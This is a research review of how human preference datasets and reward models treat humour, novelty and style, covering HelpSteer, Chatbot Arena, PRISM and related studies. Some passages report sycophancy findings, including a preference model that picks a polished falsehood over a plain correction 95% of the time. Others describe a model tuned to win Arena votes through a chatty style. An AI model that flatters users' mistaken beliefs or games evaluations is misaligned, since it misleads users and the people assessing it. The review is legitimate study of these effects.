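Whether a humour scale is worth adding depends partly on how common jokes are. Each extra scale takes up raters' time and may produce noisy data. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, HelpSteer2's raters reached 0.79 for helpfulness after the team had cleaned the data, but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Raters could easily agree even less about whether a joke works.

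In 2025 the series moved towards written comments and direct comparisons. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected written feedback and edits to train a system in which one model drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third revises it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The raters also scored each answer on essentially the same five qualities as before. Humour could still affect the helpfulness score, which was meant to include "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet".

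Two of the rules probably work against jokes. Raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers, and a joke usually makes an answer longer. The team also discarded pairs on which raters disagreed strongly, because the task might be too subjective or the raters might have missed something. A joke that delights one rater and annoys another could cause such disagreement. This is a guess, because the team didn't report how many humorous answers the filter removed.

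Wang and colleagues do recognise that such qualities matter. They give an engaging story as an example of why human preferences are still necessary, since a program can't easily verify its creativity, pace or plot. They also trained an AI judge on the new data, and part of one question in its prompt is whether an answer shows "creativity but not hallucinations".

### Choosing the quality afterwards

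A later NVIDIA project might let developers judge answers on humour again without adding a scale for it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that the top comment in some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. Votes don't record these reasons, so the team used an AI model to turn the HelpSteer3 raters' written feedback into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an answer was clear or accurate. This produced 1,414 distinct principles. The resulting reward model judges an answer by one principle at a time, which the developer chooses.

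On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, this reward model picked the better answer 76.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. Much of the gain depended on choosing a suitable principle for each type of question. The score was 70.9% when "accuracy of information" was the principle for every question. These results support recording the reasons for a preference separately, although they don't test humour.

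The team's filter may have removed humour anyway. It kept a principle only if every other rater of the same answer had mentioned something similar, which cut about 1.2 million principles to around 100,000. It seems much less likely that all three raters would mention a small joke than a factual error.

### Whether humour has come back

Humour does not appear to have returned as a separate scale in any large, general-purpose open dataset, though PRISM asked users to score creativity. SteerLM's method has outlasted the humour scale it first used. For example, *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a model on SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels as a baseline for a newer way of controlling models.

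Humour has returned in specialised datasets, where it is the main thing people judge. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) released 2,543 comparisons of AI-written one-liners from a website called Humor Arena. Visitors could choose either joke, or say that both were good or both were bad. They were judging whether the jokes worked, which OpenAssistant's scale did not measure. The "both bad" option also shows when neither joke is funny, which an ordinary comparison can't. However, the researchers used only the wins and losses to train their preference models.

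*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses existing judgements from online communities rather than newly commissioned ratings. Its humour data include posts that moderators removed from Reddit's r/Jokes forum. These data reflect real decisions, but moderators may remove a funny joke because it breaks a rule.

It may also be possible to recover a humour score from ordinary comparisons. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 550,000 pairs of answers and used only the record of which answer won. For each pair, they subtracted the list of numbers a model uses to represent the losing answer from the list for the winning answer. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, to split these differences into separate directions.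 Each direction can serve as a reward model.

They tested the 100 most prominent directions on a set of examples labelled "Humor & Entertainment". With the smaller of their two models, a single overall reward chose the right answer 69% of the time and the best direction 96%. With the larger model, the gap was narrower, 89% against 95%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the team picked the best direction by its score on the same small test, which had fewer than about a hundred examples. In the smaller model, the best direction for humour was also one of the two best for user-friendliness, so it may measure a friendly tone as much as wit. A developer would still need human humour ratings for some answers to find the right direction and check what it measures, but probably far fewer than rating the whole dataset would require.

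## Chatbot Arena, PRISM and other datasets: how jokes fare when raters judge the whole answer

OpenAssistant's volunteers scored humour directly, so NVIDIA could compare those scores with quality. Without such scores, researchers have to use raters' choices to estimate how much a joke helped. The estimates suggest that jokes help in some datasets and hurt in others.

### Finding a preference nobody asked about

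Movva and colleagues didn't decide in advance which qualities to look for. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find recurring differences.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects what it says and how. The team subtracted one answer's list from the other's, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set. Each dataset got its own set of 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
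2. **Name them.** GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of what set the answers apart. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the team dropped any feature whose description didn't fit.
3. **Estimate the effect.** The team then fitted a formula to the raters' choices, one feature at a time:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

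Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. β is a rough estimate of w, the weight that raters give to a quality through their overall verdicts. The length term matters particularly for jokes, because a one-liner is usually shorter than proper advice and raters tend to prefer longer answers. Without this term, β for jokes would include the effect of their being short.

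The method recovers a good part of what raters respond to. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. In the Community Alignment dataset, some raters also explained why they chose an answer. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those it had not found there.

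Community Alignment also shows that a dataset can reveal a preference only if its answers differ in the relevant way. A single model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote all four answers to each prompt. The answers differ a lot in what they recommend but little in style, and none of the 31 features that the team could name concerns humour. A reward model trained only on data like this would learn almost nothing about how to score jokes.

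### Where jokes win and where they lose

Each dataset had its own features, so the team wrote a common list of 12 descriptions to compare them. For 10,000 pairs of answers per dataset, they used a small version of GPT-5 to judge which answer fitted each description better. One description was "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice". Another was an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis as examples.

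Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models' answers, but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised the rate a good deal on Arena but lowered it in PRISM, where informality had the largest effect of any of the 12 descriptions.

The datasets differ in so many ways that it's hard to pick one explanation. In the Reddit data, people wrote the answers as comments and readers rated them by upvoting. The dataset includes a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Readers who upvote a joke probably don't have the problem the question describes. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own questions, and the researchers had encouraged them to bring up contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a breezy tone could easily annoy them. In HH-RLHF,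 a neutral tone without profanity raised the win rate by 14 percentage points, so flippant answers may lose partly because some of them are also crude.

The effect on Reddit is small. When a comment responded with a witty joke or one-liner instead of advice, its win rate was 3 points higher. The increase was 7 points for slang and 31 for concise, direct advice. Even if the 3 points mean that the joke wins 53 times out of 100, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is only about 0.12.

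The 3-point effect may also be noise. Only 12 of the 25 named Reddit features passed the team's test for statistical significance, and 11 features had effects of 7 points or more, so a 3-point effect probably wasn't among the 12. Another Reddit feature, a curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice, was associated with a win rate 3 points lower. If both effects are real, readers distinguish between a witty reply and a merely rude one, a difference that a scale for the amount of humour would miss.

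A bigger problem with using these numbers to decide whether jokes improve answers is that the descriptions concern jokes told *instead of* advice. A rater in HH-RLHF who rejects one may have nothing against the joke and simply want the advice. The Venus answer about a very long Monday gives the same figure as a plain answer and adds a quip, but nobody in this analysis compared answers like that with their plain versions.

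Like the penalty for mentioning sustainability, these effects are correlations. In the tables of the October 2025 version, Movva and colleagues counted how many features "affect" preference. They changed the word to "predict" in the version published at ICLR 2026.

The method also uses only the answers, not the prompts, which makes the result for Tulu 3, a mixture of data for training open models, hard to interpret. A serious tone without humour lowered the win rate by 12 points, but so did avoiding imaginative storytelling, and writing something creative instead of an analysis lowered it by 8. The simplest explanation is that some prompts asked for a story or a joke and others asked for an analysis, and raters marked down answers that ignored the request. In that case, the result would be little evidence of whether they enjoy humour in answers to other prompts.

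The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate raters' choices. Their results therefore can't show whether a joke helps a wrong answer beat a right one.

### "Funny" and "entertaining" in HH-RLHF

In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did ask explicitly about entertainment, but they asked a model. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 24 qualities, including which answer was more entertaining, funnier or more engaging, meaning that it captivated the reader's interest and imagination. For each quality, a pair scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. They then estimated how much each quality contributed to the human verdict when all the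 others were equal.

Together the 24 qualities predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single quality changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that was funnier than its rival but otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time.

The ceiling is looser than it looks because the qualities overlap. A good joke would probably make an answer funnier, more entertaining and more engaging. If all three qualities had the maximum effect in the same direction, the combined win rate would be about 67%. GPT-4's definition of "well written" also included writing interestingly, and its definition of "informative" included interesting information, so some of a joke's effect could be attributed to either quality.

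This is consistent with the finding that flippant jokes lose in HH-RLHF, because Sharma and colleagues held relevance and informativeness constant, whereas a joke told instead of advice scores badly on both. A developer could discourage jokes that replace advice without penalising other humour, provided the data distinguish the two.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would win, though an authoritative tone did even better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. The team then tested how an overall score weighs truth against good writing, using 266 common misconceptions and the preference model used to train Claude 2. They wrote short, plain corrections and generated polished answers that agreed with the user's mistake. The preference model chose the polished falsehood over the plain correction 95% of the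 time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time.

None of those answers had to be funny, so this is indirect evidence about wit. It shows that raters who give the whole answer a single score can favor presentation over truth, and that true answers do much better when they are well written.

### What happens when developers mix datasets

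Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. Suppose that answers with a joke win 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% in another, and that the reward model can't tell which dataset a pair came from. It will learn from the combined win rate:

| Pairs from the dataset that likes jokes | Pairs from the dataset that dislikes them | Combined win rate for the joke | Reward for a joke |
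|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 90% | 10% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 25% | 75% | 45% | −0.20 |

In the first row, the preferences cancel out and the model learns to treat jokes as irrelevant, a view neither group of raters holds. In the other rows, the model learns the preference in the larger dataset. Developers usually choose the proportions for other reasons, such as how much data they could get, so how the model treats jokes is a side effect.

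Reward models can often distinguish between datasets, because Reddit questions are written differently from PRISM conversations. A model might therefore learn to favour jokes when a prompt sounds like Reddit. That would sometimes be right, but people can also ask serious medical questions in a casual style. Movva and colleagues expect conflicting preferences either to cancel out or to influence the model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF doesn't explicitly represent disagreement. They didn't test which happens with humour by training models on different mixtures of datasets.

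A humour label would let developers check for the conflict before mixing datasets. They could estimate the weight on jokes in each dataset and then decide which one they wanted. The original raters need not supply the label. The team added theirs afterwards using a small AI model, which must be far cheaper than asking thousands of people to fill in another scale. An AI judge can presumably detect a joke more reliably than it can tell whether the joke is funny, and detection may be enough for this purpose.

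### Chatbot Arena and its corrections

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie before the site reveals the models' names. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. A taste for jokes among visitors can shape models because companies have used the votes for training and also care about their rank.

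Voters had other strong preferences. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were appropriate. In the pairs with the strongest signs of a refusal, Movva and colleagues found that voters had overwhelmingly chosen answers containing sexual, toxic or otherwise unsafe material.

The team swapped the winner and the loser in the pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. With no swaps, the model picked the right answer on a safety test 8.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. After 1,000 swaps it reached 46.2%, and its accuracy on other tests, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. A developer could try the same thing with pairs in which a joke beat a useful answer. The team didn't test this, and deciding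 which of those votes are mistakes would be harder, since some people did want the joke.

Arena has its own method for dealing with formatting, which it calls style control. It adds differences in style to the formula that produces the leaderboard:

P(A wins) = σ(rA − rB + γ × difference in style)

The style terms count things like length, headings, bold text and lists. Arena estimates their weights, γ, together with the models' scores, r, then ranks the models by r, which should no longer include credit for formatting. *ODIN* does something close to this for length inside a reward model. But the style terms don't measure humour. If one model jokes more than the others and voters like it, r still includes the benefit, and removing it would require measuring how much each answer jokes. So one use for a humour score is to subtract the effect of humour from a ranking.

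### Llama 4 Maverick

A model from Meta showed how much presentation could matter on Arena. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, its announcement cited a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it in second place. The version that developers could download was different. Readers who compared the two noticed that the experimental model wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis.

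Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. Its early analysis suggested that style and tone had been important. The model had ranked fifth with style control applied. Arena also said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and it tightened its rules for submissions. The version Meta released came 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena later added another correction for emojis and emotional tone.

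The two versions could have differed in many ways, so the drop from second to 32nd doesn't show how much jokes or emojis contributed, or that the experimental version was less accurate. Style control accounted for only three places, so much of the drop came from qualities it didn't measure, possibly including tone.

Willingness to answer seems to have been one of them. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's scores with the 1,000 swapped votes, Llama 4 Maverick (apparently the experimental version, judging by the label on their chart) fell five places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its win rate against an evenly matched model from 50% to about 66%. If a cheerful model never refuses, some of the wins that seem due to its charm may come from prompts that its rivals refused.

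### PRISM's question about creativity

PRISM is unusual because it asked people about particular qualities as well as collecting overall ratings. In late 2023 it recruited participants from around the world and first asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities were in an AI model, including that it "produces responses that are creative and inspiring". Participants then chatted with some of 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they scored their favourite opening answer on seven of the qualities and said how much each had mattered to their choice.

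Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings by 1,396 participants. The average scores were:

| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Importance to the actual choice | Score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
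| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Creativity came second to last beforehand and last afterwards. Participants still rated it 62 out of 100 as a reason for their choice, so they didn't consider it trivial. PRISM's subject matter probably lowered the figure, since 61% of the conversations were, by design, about the participant's values or a controversial topic. "Creative and inspiring" is also a poor match for entertainment value, because it would include a moving poem but might not include a pun.

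The ratings themselves were closely linked to length. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. They also built a simple text measure for each quality in the survey, and none was as strongly linked to the ratings as length. Relevance to the prompt came closest, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings added 1.93.

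This doesn't prove that people care more about length than about helpfulness or creativity, because the text measures are crude. The team measured creativity by variety of vocabulary, which wouldn't detect a joke made of ordinary words, and factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, without checking whether anything was true. Longer answers may also contain more of what people want.

The creativity marks are more worrying for a named entertainment score. Participants gave somewhat higher creativity marks to chosen answers that had more lists and headings than the alternatives, and lower marks to those with more refusal language. The effects are small, but a list is no more creative than the same points in a paragraph. If developers rewarded such a score, the model could raise it by adding bullet points, and people might go on reporting that its answers were more creative.

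The reanalysis also has evidence that the labels mean more to raters than "I liked it". When participants explained a choice, the importance they gave to a quality followed their own score for that quality much more closely than their scores for the other six. People who said beforehand that a quality was relatively important also gave higher ratings to models that *other* participants had judged strong on it. That link disappeared on average when the team mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing an interest in creativity with a model's reputation for safety. But the models' reputations for the seven qualities were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92, so much of any one score reflects general approval.

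PRISM's creativity scores would be awkward to train on because participants scored only their favourite answer. The data don't show whether the rejected answers were more or less creative. A developer would need scores for both the chosen and rejected answers to estimate how much entertainment influences choices.

Asking people in advance how much they value creativity didn't help predict their choices either. A model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time, and adding participants' stated priorities didn't detectably improve it. Participants' specific requests in earlier conversations were more informative. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in later conversations, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

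The same may be true of humour, since a user who says "fewer jokes, please" has given clearer guidance than one who rates creativity at 70 out of 100. But even the remarks improved the predictions by only 0.13 percentage points. A typical participant contributed six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half. Learning one person's taste in jokes from their ratings would probably take many more conversations.

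## Experiments on whether raters reward surprising answers

Votes on existing answers can't isolate the effect of surprise, because the winning and losing answers usually differ in other ways too. Some researchers have tried to isolate it by comparing equally correct answers, changing a chatbot's vocabulary, or asking for new scores on an idea after someone had tested it. Some of these studies suggest that people prefer the familiar, while others suggest they prefer the unusual.

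### A preference for familiar wording

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks for typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar wording over unusual wording of equal quality. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. The researchers suspected that the same tendency affects preference data and makes trained models repeat themselves. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

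To measure familiarity, they used base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to please raters. A base model gives a higher probability to wording that resembles what people usually write. The team assumed that the reward implied by raters' choices has two main parts:

reward = true quality + α × log P(answer)

Here P(answer) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer. A positive α means raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, and an α of zero means familiarity makes no difference to them.

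The team estimated α from HelpSteer's separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable answer usually had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer that was more probable than the other by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs had the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward gap of nearly 0.4, about the same as for a joke that is preferred 60% of the time.

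Part of this may reflect clarity rather than bias, since familiar wording is often clearer and clarity is a good reason to call an answer more helpful. Length could also contribute. Later words in a text are usually easier to predict than the first few, so longer answers have a higher average probability per word. HelpSteer's raters somewhat favoured longer answers, and the analysis adjusted for correctness but not for length or coherence.

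The team also found that, in four preference datasets, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the comparison didn't hold correctness constant, and a good answer may be more predictable than a bad one.

An answer can also state a surprising fact in ordinary words, as "About 243 Earth days, which is longer than its year" does about Venus's rotation. A base model would probably find this much more likely than "About 243 Earth days, as the teapot counts its velvet". Typicality bias could therefore lower ratings for the nonsensical answer without lowering them for the surprising one.

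### How a slight preference narrows a model's range

If β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to:

P(answer)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent γ matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the likely answers become likelier and the unlikely ones rarer. Here is an invented example with three equally funny jokes:

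| Joke | Before training | After training, if α = β | After training, if α = 2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| Least familiar | 10% | 2% | Under 1% |

If raters lean even slightly towards the first joke when they can't tell which is better, that is enough to make the third disappear from the model's output, though no rater dislikes it. So a developer who leaves entertainment off the rating form may still be training the model to be predictable.

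The formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The team estimated α at 0.57 from the average log probability per token (a word or part of one), but the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate can't be used directly in the formula.

*Verbalized Sampling* also measures the diversity of answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, using copies its developers published after each stage of training. The diversity score is 0% if all the answers to a prompt are alike and 100% if they are unrelated. With ordinary prompts, it fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after direct preference optimisation. Some of that fall came before preference optimisation, while the model was learning to imitate written answers, so preference data can't account for all of it.

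Research on the cause of repetition is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which imitation training preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation training can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes.

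Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no new ratings. The user asks for five jokes, with a probability for each, instead of one. Averaged over several models, the diversity of jokes rose from 30.0% to 62.5%, while an AI judge's quality score fell from 84.0 to 82.8. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy. The models could evidently still produce less familiar jokes, so developers may be able to reduce repetition without rating wit. But the jokes didn't get better, and improving them would still require someone to judge which ones are funny. Some developers change the training objective instead. For example, CRPO, a method listed in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

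### Rarer words in a 2019 chatbot

*What makes a good conversation?*, by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), tested how people reacted to changes in a chatbot's vocabulary. The bot was far weaker than current models and often gave dull replies such as "I like all kinds of music." Each time it chose its next word, the researchers gave a bonus to rare words, meaning those that appeared in few replies in their dataset.

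The size of the bonus strongly affected the bot's replies. When a user mentioned studying law, the bot with a small bonus said it sounded like fun and asked how long they had been studying. The bot with a much larger bonus replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test."

In the main evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with a bot for six turns and then answered several questions, including "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" More than 100 people rated each version. On a scale from 1 to 4, the bot without the bonus averaged 2.84 for interest, and two versions with moderate bonuses averaged 2.94 and 2.93. These gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

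This surprised the team, so they had crowdworkers read two of the finished conversations side by side and answer "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" Against the bot with no bonus, the bot with the stronger bonus won 84.1% of the time and the bot with the weaker bonus won 75.5% of the time. A third version, trained to use rarer words, won 56.2% of the time, even though its ordinary interest score had been slightly below the original bot's.

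After the team discarded unreliable raters, each comparison had about 300 judgements. Agreement between raters averaged 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good for something as subjective as interest, and it suggests that the comparisons detected a real difference that the ordinary ratings had missed.

See and colleagues offer two explanations. First, interest is subjective, so one person's "a little interesting" may be another's "very interesting", and differences between people can hide differences between bots. In a direct comparison, each rater applies one standard to both bots. Second, people may have rated the task instead of the bot. They were exchanging invented personal details with a stranger, and there may be a limit to how interesting that can be. The wording of the questions supports this, since the first asked about the conversation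 and the second about the speaker. Another possible reason is that people in the second test were reading other people's chats and could pay more attention because they didn't have to think of the next reply.

The stronger bonus made the bot more interesting but lowered its score for making sense from 3.58 to 3.41 and its score for fluency from 3.53 to 3.34. When the team raised the bonus further, the score for making sense fell to 2.87 and the score for interest fell to 2.49, well below the original bot's. The research that Fayn and colleagues summarise would predict this result.

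On the team's scale of word rarity, the original bot scored 0.177 and people in the same kind of conversation scored 0.212. The weaker bonus raised the bot's score to 0.212 and the stronger one raised it to 0.255. Raters who preferred the weaker bonus were therefore choosing a bot whose words were about as rare as a person's. The experiment is good evidence that people notice when a chatbot is duller than they are, but it doesn't show that they want current models to be more unusual. It also can't show what happens to accuracy, because the bot's life story was invented.

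### Research ideas before and after testing

Reviewers of research proposals are supposed to reward novelty. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to propose new ways of prompting language models and had a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers would judge the ideas rather than the phrasing.

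Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether each idea came from an AI or a researcher. On a ten-point scale, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The AI's advantage in overall score, 4.85 to 4.68, was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' ideas may not have been their best, since most researchers came up with theirs on the spot and, on average, they placed them in the top 43% of their past ideas.

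Novelty seems to have influenced reviewers' overall scores much more than feasibility did. Overall scores had a correlation of 0.725 with novelty and 0.854 with excitement, but only 0.097 with feasibility. Some of this could be because reviewers who liked an idea scored it higher on several measures at once. The overall scores were also unreliable. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

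The AI's ideas were novel but repetitive. Of the 4,000 rough ideas it generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. A reviewer who reads one proposal can't see this repetition. Raters who score the entertainment value of one answer at a time would also miss it, since a joke could delight each new user even if the model tells it to everyone.

In a follow-up study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers who hadn't written them. Each spent about 100 hours building the method, testing it and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI. The average scores for the same ideas were:

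| Quality (1–10) | AI ideas before testing | AI ideas after | Human ideas before testing | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. After testing, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance.

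In the first round, reviewers often assumed that an idea would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments went well. Reviewers in the second round could see how the experiments had gone, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers had to scale back some AI ideas. For six of them, they used automatic tests instead of the planned studies with human judges, but removing those six ideas didn't change the result.

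The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because failure doesn't make a method less original. Reviewers may have recognised older methods more easily once they saw the details. Or disappointing results may have lowered every score, as irrelevant answers lost marks for factuality in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Either way, the first novelty scores partly reflected what reviewers expected the ideas to become.

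These studies used AI from 2024, so the scores provide little evidence of how good current models' ideas are. The weakness in the ratings could easily remain, because a better model can also write a proposal that sounds more promising than it is.

### News that would be interesting if true

A surprising claim can stop being interesting once the reader decides it's false. In *If this account is true it is most enormously wonderful*, a study of why people share fake news, Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2020) tried to measure interest separately from belief by asking how interesting a story would be if it were true. A reader might rate a report of fossils on Mars highly on that question without believing it.

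*A missing factor helping explain why people share misinformation* summarizes three experiments with 904 participants in total. Participants in the United States saw ten stories in random order, five true and five fake. They rated how accurate each story seemed, how interesting it would be if true, and how likely they would be to share it.

Participants found the fake stories less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true. They were more willing to share stories that they considered accurate and stories that they thought would be interesting if true. Overall they preferred to share the true ones, so the greater appeal of the fake stories didn't fully make up for doubts about them. Altay and colleagues also found that their new measure, how interesting a story would be if true, differed from ordinary interestingness, as one would expect if people find a story less interesting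 when they doubt it.

These relationships between ratings and stated intentions show that a reader can find a claim both doubtful and appealing. They don't prove that making a story more interesting would lead people to share it.

People may give more weight to accuracy when deciding what to share if they are also asked to judge it. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes experiments that randomly assigned people either to judge headlines' accuracy or to say whether they would share them. Those judging accuracy were often good at telling true from false, but truth usually had very little effect on what the others wanted to share. Altay and colleagues' participants answered both questions, which may have made accuracy matter more to their sharing decisions.

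Whether a story is true seems to affect people's curiosity about it less than their willingness to share it. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), participants judged each story's accuracy and then said whether they would share it and whether they wanted to read more. They were willing to share 11% of the true stories and 7% of the false ones, but there was no significant difference in how often they wanted to read more. A chatbot rewarded for follow-up questions could have a similar problem, since false claims may prompt as many questions as true ones.

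People who care about accuracy also share claims because they seem interesting. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter and asked why they had shared information they weren't sure was true. About 37% said it had seemed interesting, and 12% cited its entertainment value.

However, surprise isn't always why people share information. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* reports two controlled experiments in which people more often shared information that fitted their beliefs than information that didn't, although they found the belief-consistent information less surprising. The researchers also varied novelty directly, but this affected neither sharing nor how surprised people felt.

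### Why the results differ

HelpSteer's contractors judged helpfulness, while See and colleagues' crowdworkers chose the more interesting speaker. The same person could find a plain answer more helpful and an unusual one more interesting.

The studies also differ in that Zhang and colleagues measured familiar wording, whereas Si and colleagues removed most differences in wording and asked about the ideas. Both findings could be true if people like new ideas in familiar language, which is how good popular science is often written. A developer who rewarded rare words hoping for interesting content could get neither new ideas nor familiar language.

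The effect of rarity also depends on the starting point. See and colleagues began with a bot that was duller than a person, and found that a moderate increase in rarity helped while a large one hurt. Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to reward and log probability, which can't show a peak in the middle. If raters like slightly unusual answers but strongly dislike very strange ones, the line could still show an overall preference for familiar answers.

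As with jokes, the task affects how much surprise is welcome. An odd reply does little harm in small talk, but someone who asks how to descale a kettle mostly wants instructions that work.

Being able to check a claim probably matters most when raters judge accuracy. Reviewers of untested ideas gave high marks for what the ideas promised, and the AI's ideas lost their lead once results were available. Most raters of chatbot answers are more like the reviewers of untested ideas, because they see a claim without the evidence for it. They may reward a surprising claim that they would have marked down after looking it up.

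None of these experiments had raters choose between a plain and a surprising version of a correct answer, with the same facts in both. Zhang and colleagues matched answers on correctness but used existing answers that differed in other ways. See and colleagues changed the wording themselves, but in conversations with no facts to get right. A better test would keep the length and stated confidence the same in both versions. Some raters would choose the more helpful version and others the more interesting one, and half of each group could consult a source. Adding pairs in which the surprising version contains an error would show how much accuracy raters give up for interest.

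Until someone runs that test, Altay and colleagues' question is a useful model for an entertainment score. A form could ask, "If everything in this answer is correct, how interesting is it?" and have someone with access to sources judge accuracy separately. This wording would also make clear that a false answer can get the top interest score, so a developer who used the score as a reward would need to screen answers for accuracy first. It may help to put the accuracy question first on the form. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that having seen a headline before does less to make it seem true when people think about accuracy from the start.

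## Warmth training, Moloch's Bargain and Kimi K2: what happens to accuracy and calibration

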